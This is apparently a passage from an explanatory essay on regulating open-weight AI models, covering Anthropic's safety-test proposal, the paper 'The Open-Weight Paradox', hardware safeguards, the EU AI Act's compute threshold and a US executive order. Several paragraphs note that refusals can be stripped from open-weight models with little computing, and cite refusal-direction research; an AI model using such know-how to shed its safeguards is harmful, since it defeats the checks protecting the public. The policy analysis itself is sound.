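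Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but would exempt small developers' less capable models. It disputes the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. It fears that a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. It also accepts that the tests would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement.

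Under the same tests, a capable open-weight model may fail where an equally capable closed model passes if testers consider what a model can do after tampering, as they should. The proposal doesn't specify what happens to a model that fails. If the developer couldn't publish its weights, the rule would restrict the most capable open-weight models without banning all of them.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative may push people towards smuggled chips, informal copies and less accountable providers. Such restrictions would also make poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies. The paper cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors that AI needs. Where nobody can afford to train a large model, downloading one may be the only way to have a capable model under local control.

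The paper's point about dependence is strong, but its evidence that restrictions make the world less safe is weaker. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. This shows that people evade controls, but it doesn't show that controls achieve nothing. A control that stops most amateurs and only delays the rest could still reduce harm.

The paper recommends building safeguards into hardware instead, so that chips could prove what they had run and limit large unapproved jobs. This might work for training a new model, but removing refusals takes far less computing, even for a model as large as GLM-5.3. A limit low enough to stop that would also stop a lot of ordinary research, and it wouldn't apply to chips already in use.

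Researchers also have reason to defend open weights. Arditi's discovery of the refusal direction and Cao and colleagues' probes both required access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for closed models. Much of this research could still be done on models too weak to be dangerous, so its value is a better reason to publish many models than to publish all of them.

### Rules already in force

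The EU's AI Act, the main binding law in this area, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights.

The threshold can miss capable models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs

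$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, just below the line. Fine-tuning the same model on a million tokens takes one fifteen-millionth as much.

Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's legal duties only if the change is significant. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that removing refusals takes too little computing power to count as significant, although it may be the most dangerous change anyone makes. Even if the law did cover it, an anonymous uploader would be hard to hold responsible.

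In the United States, a June 2026 executive order directed agencies to set up pre-release reviews of advanced models, but developers can choose whether to take part.
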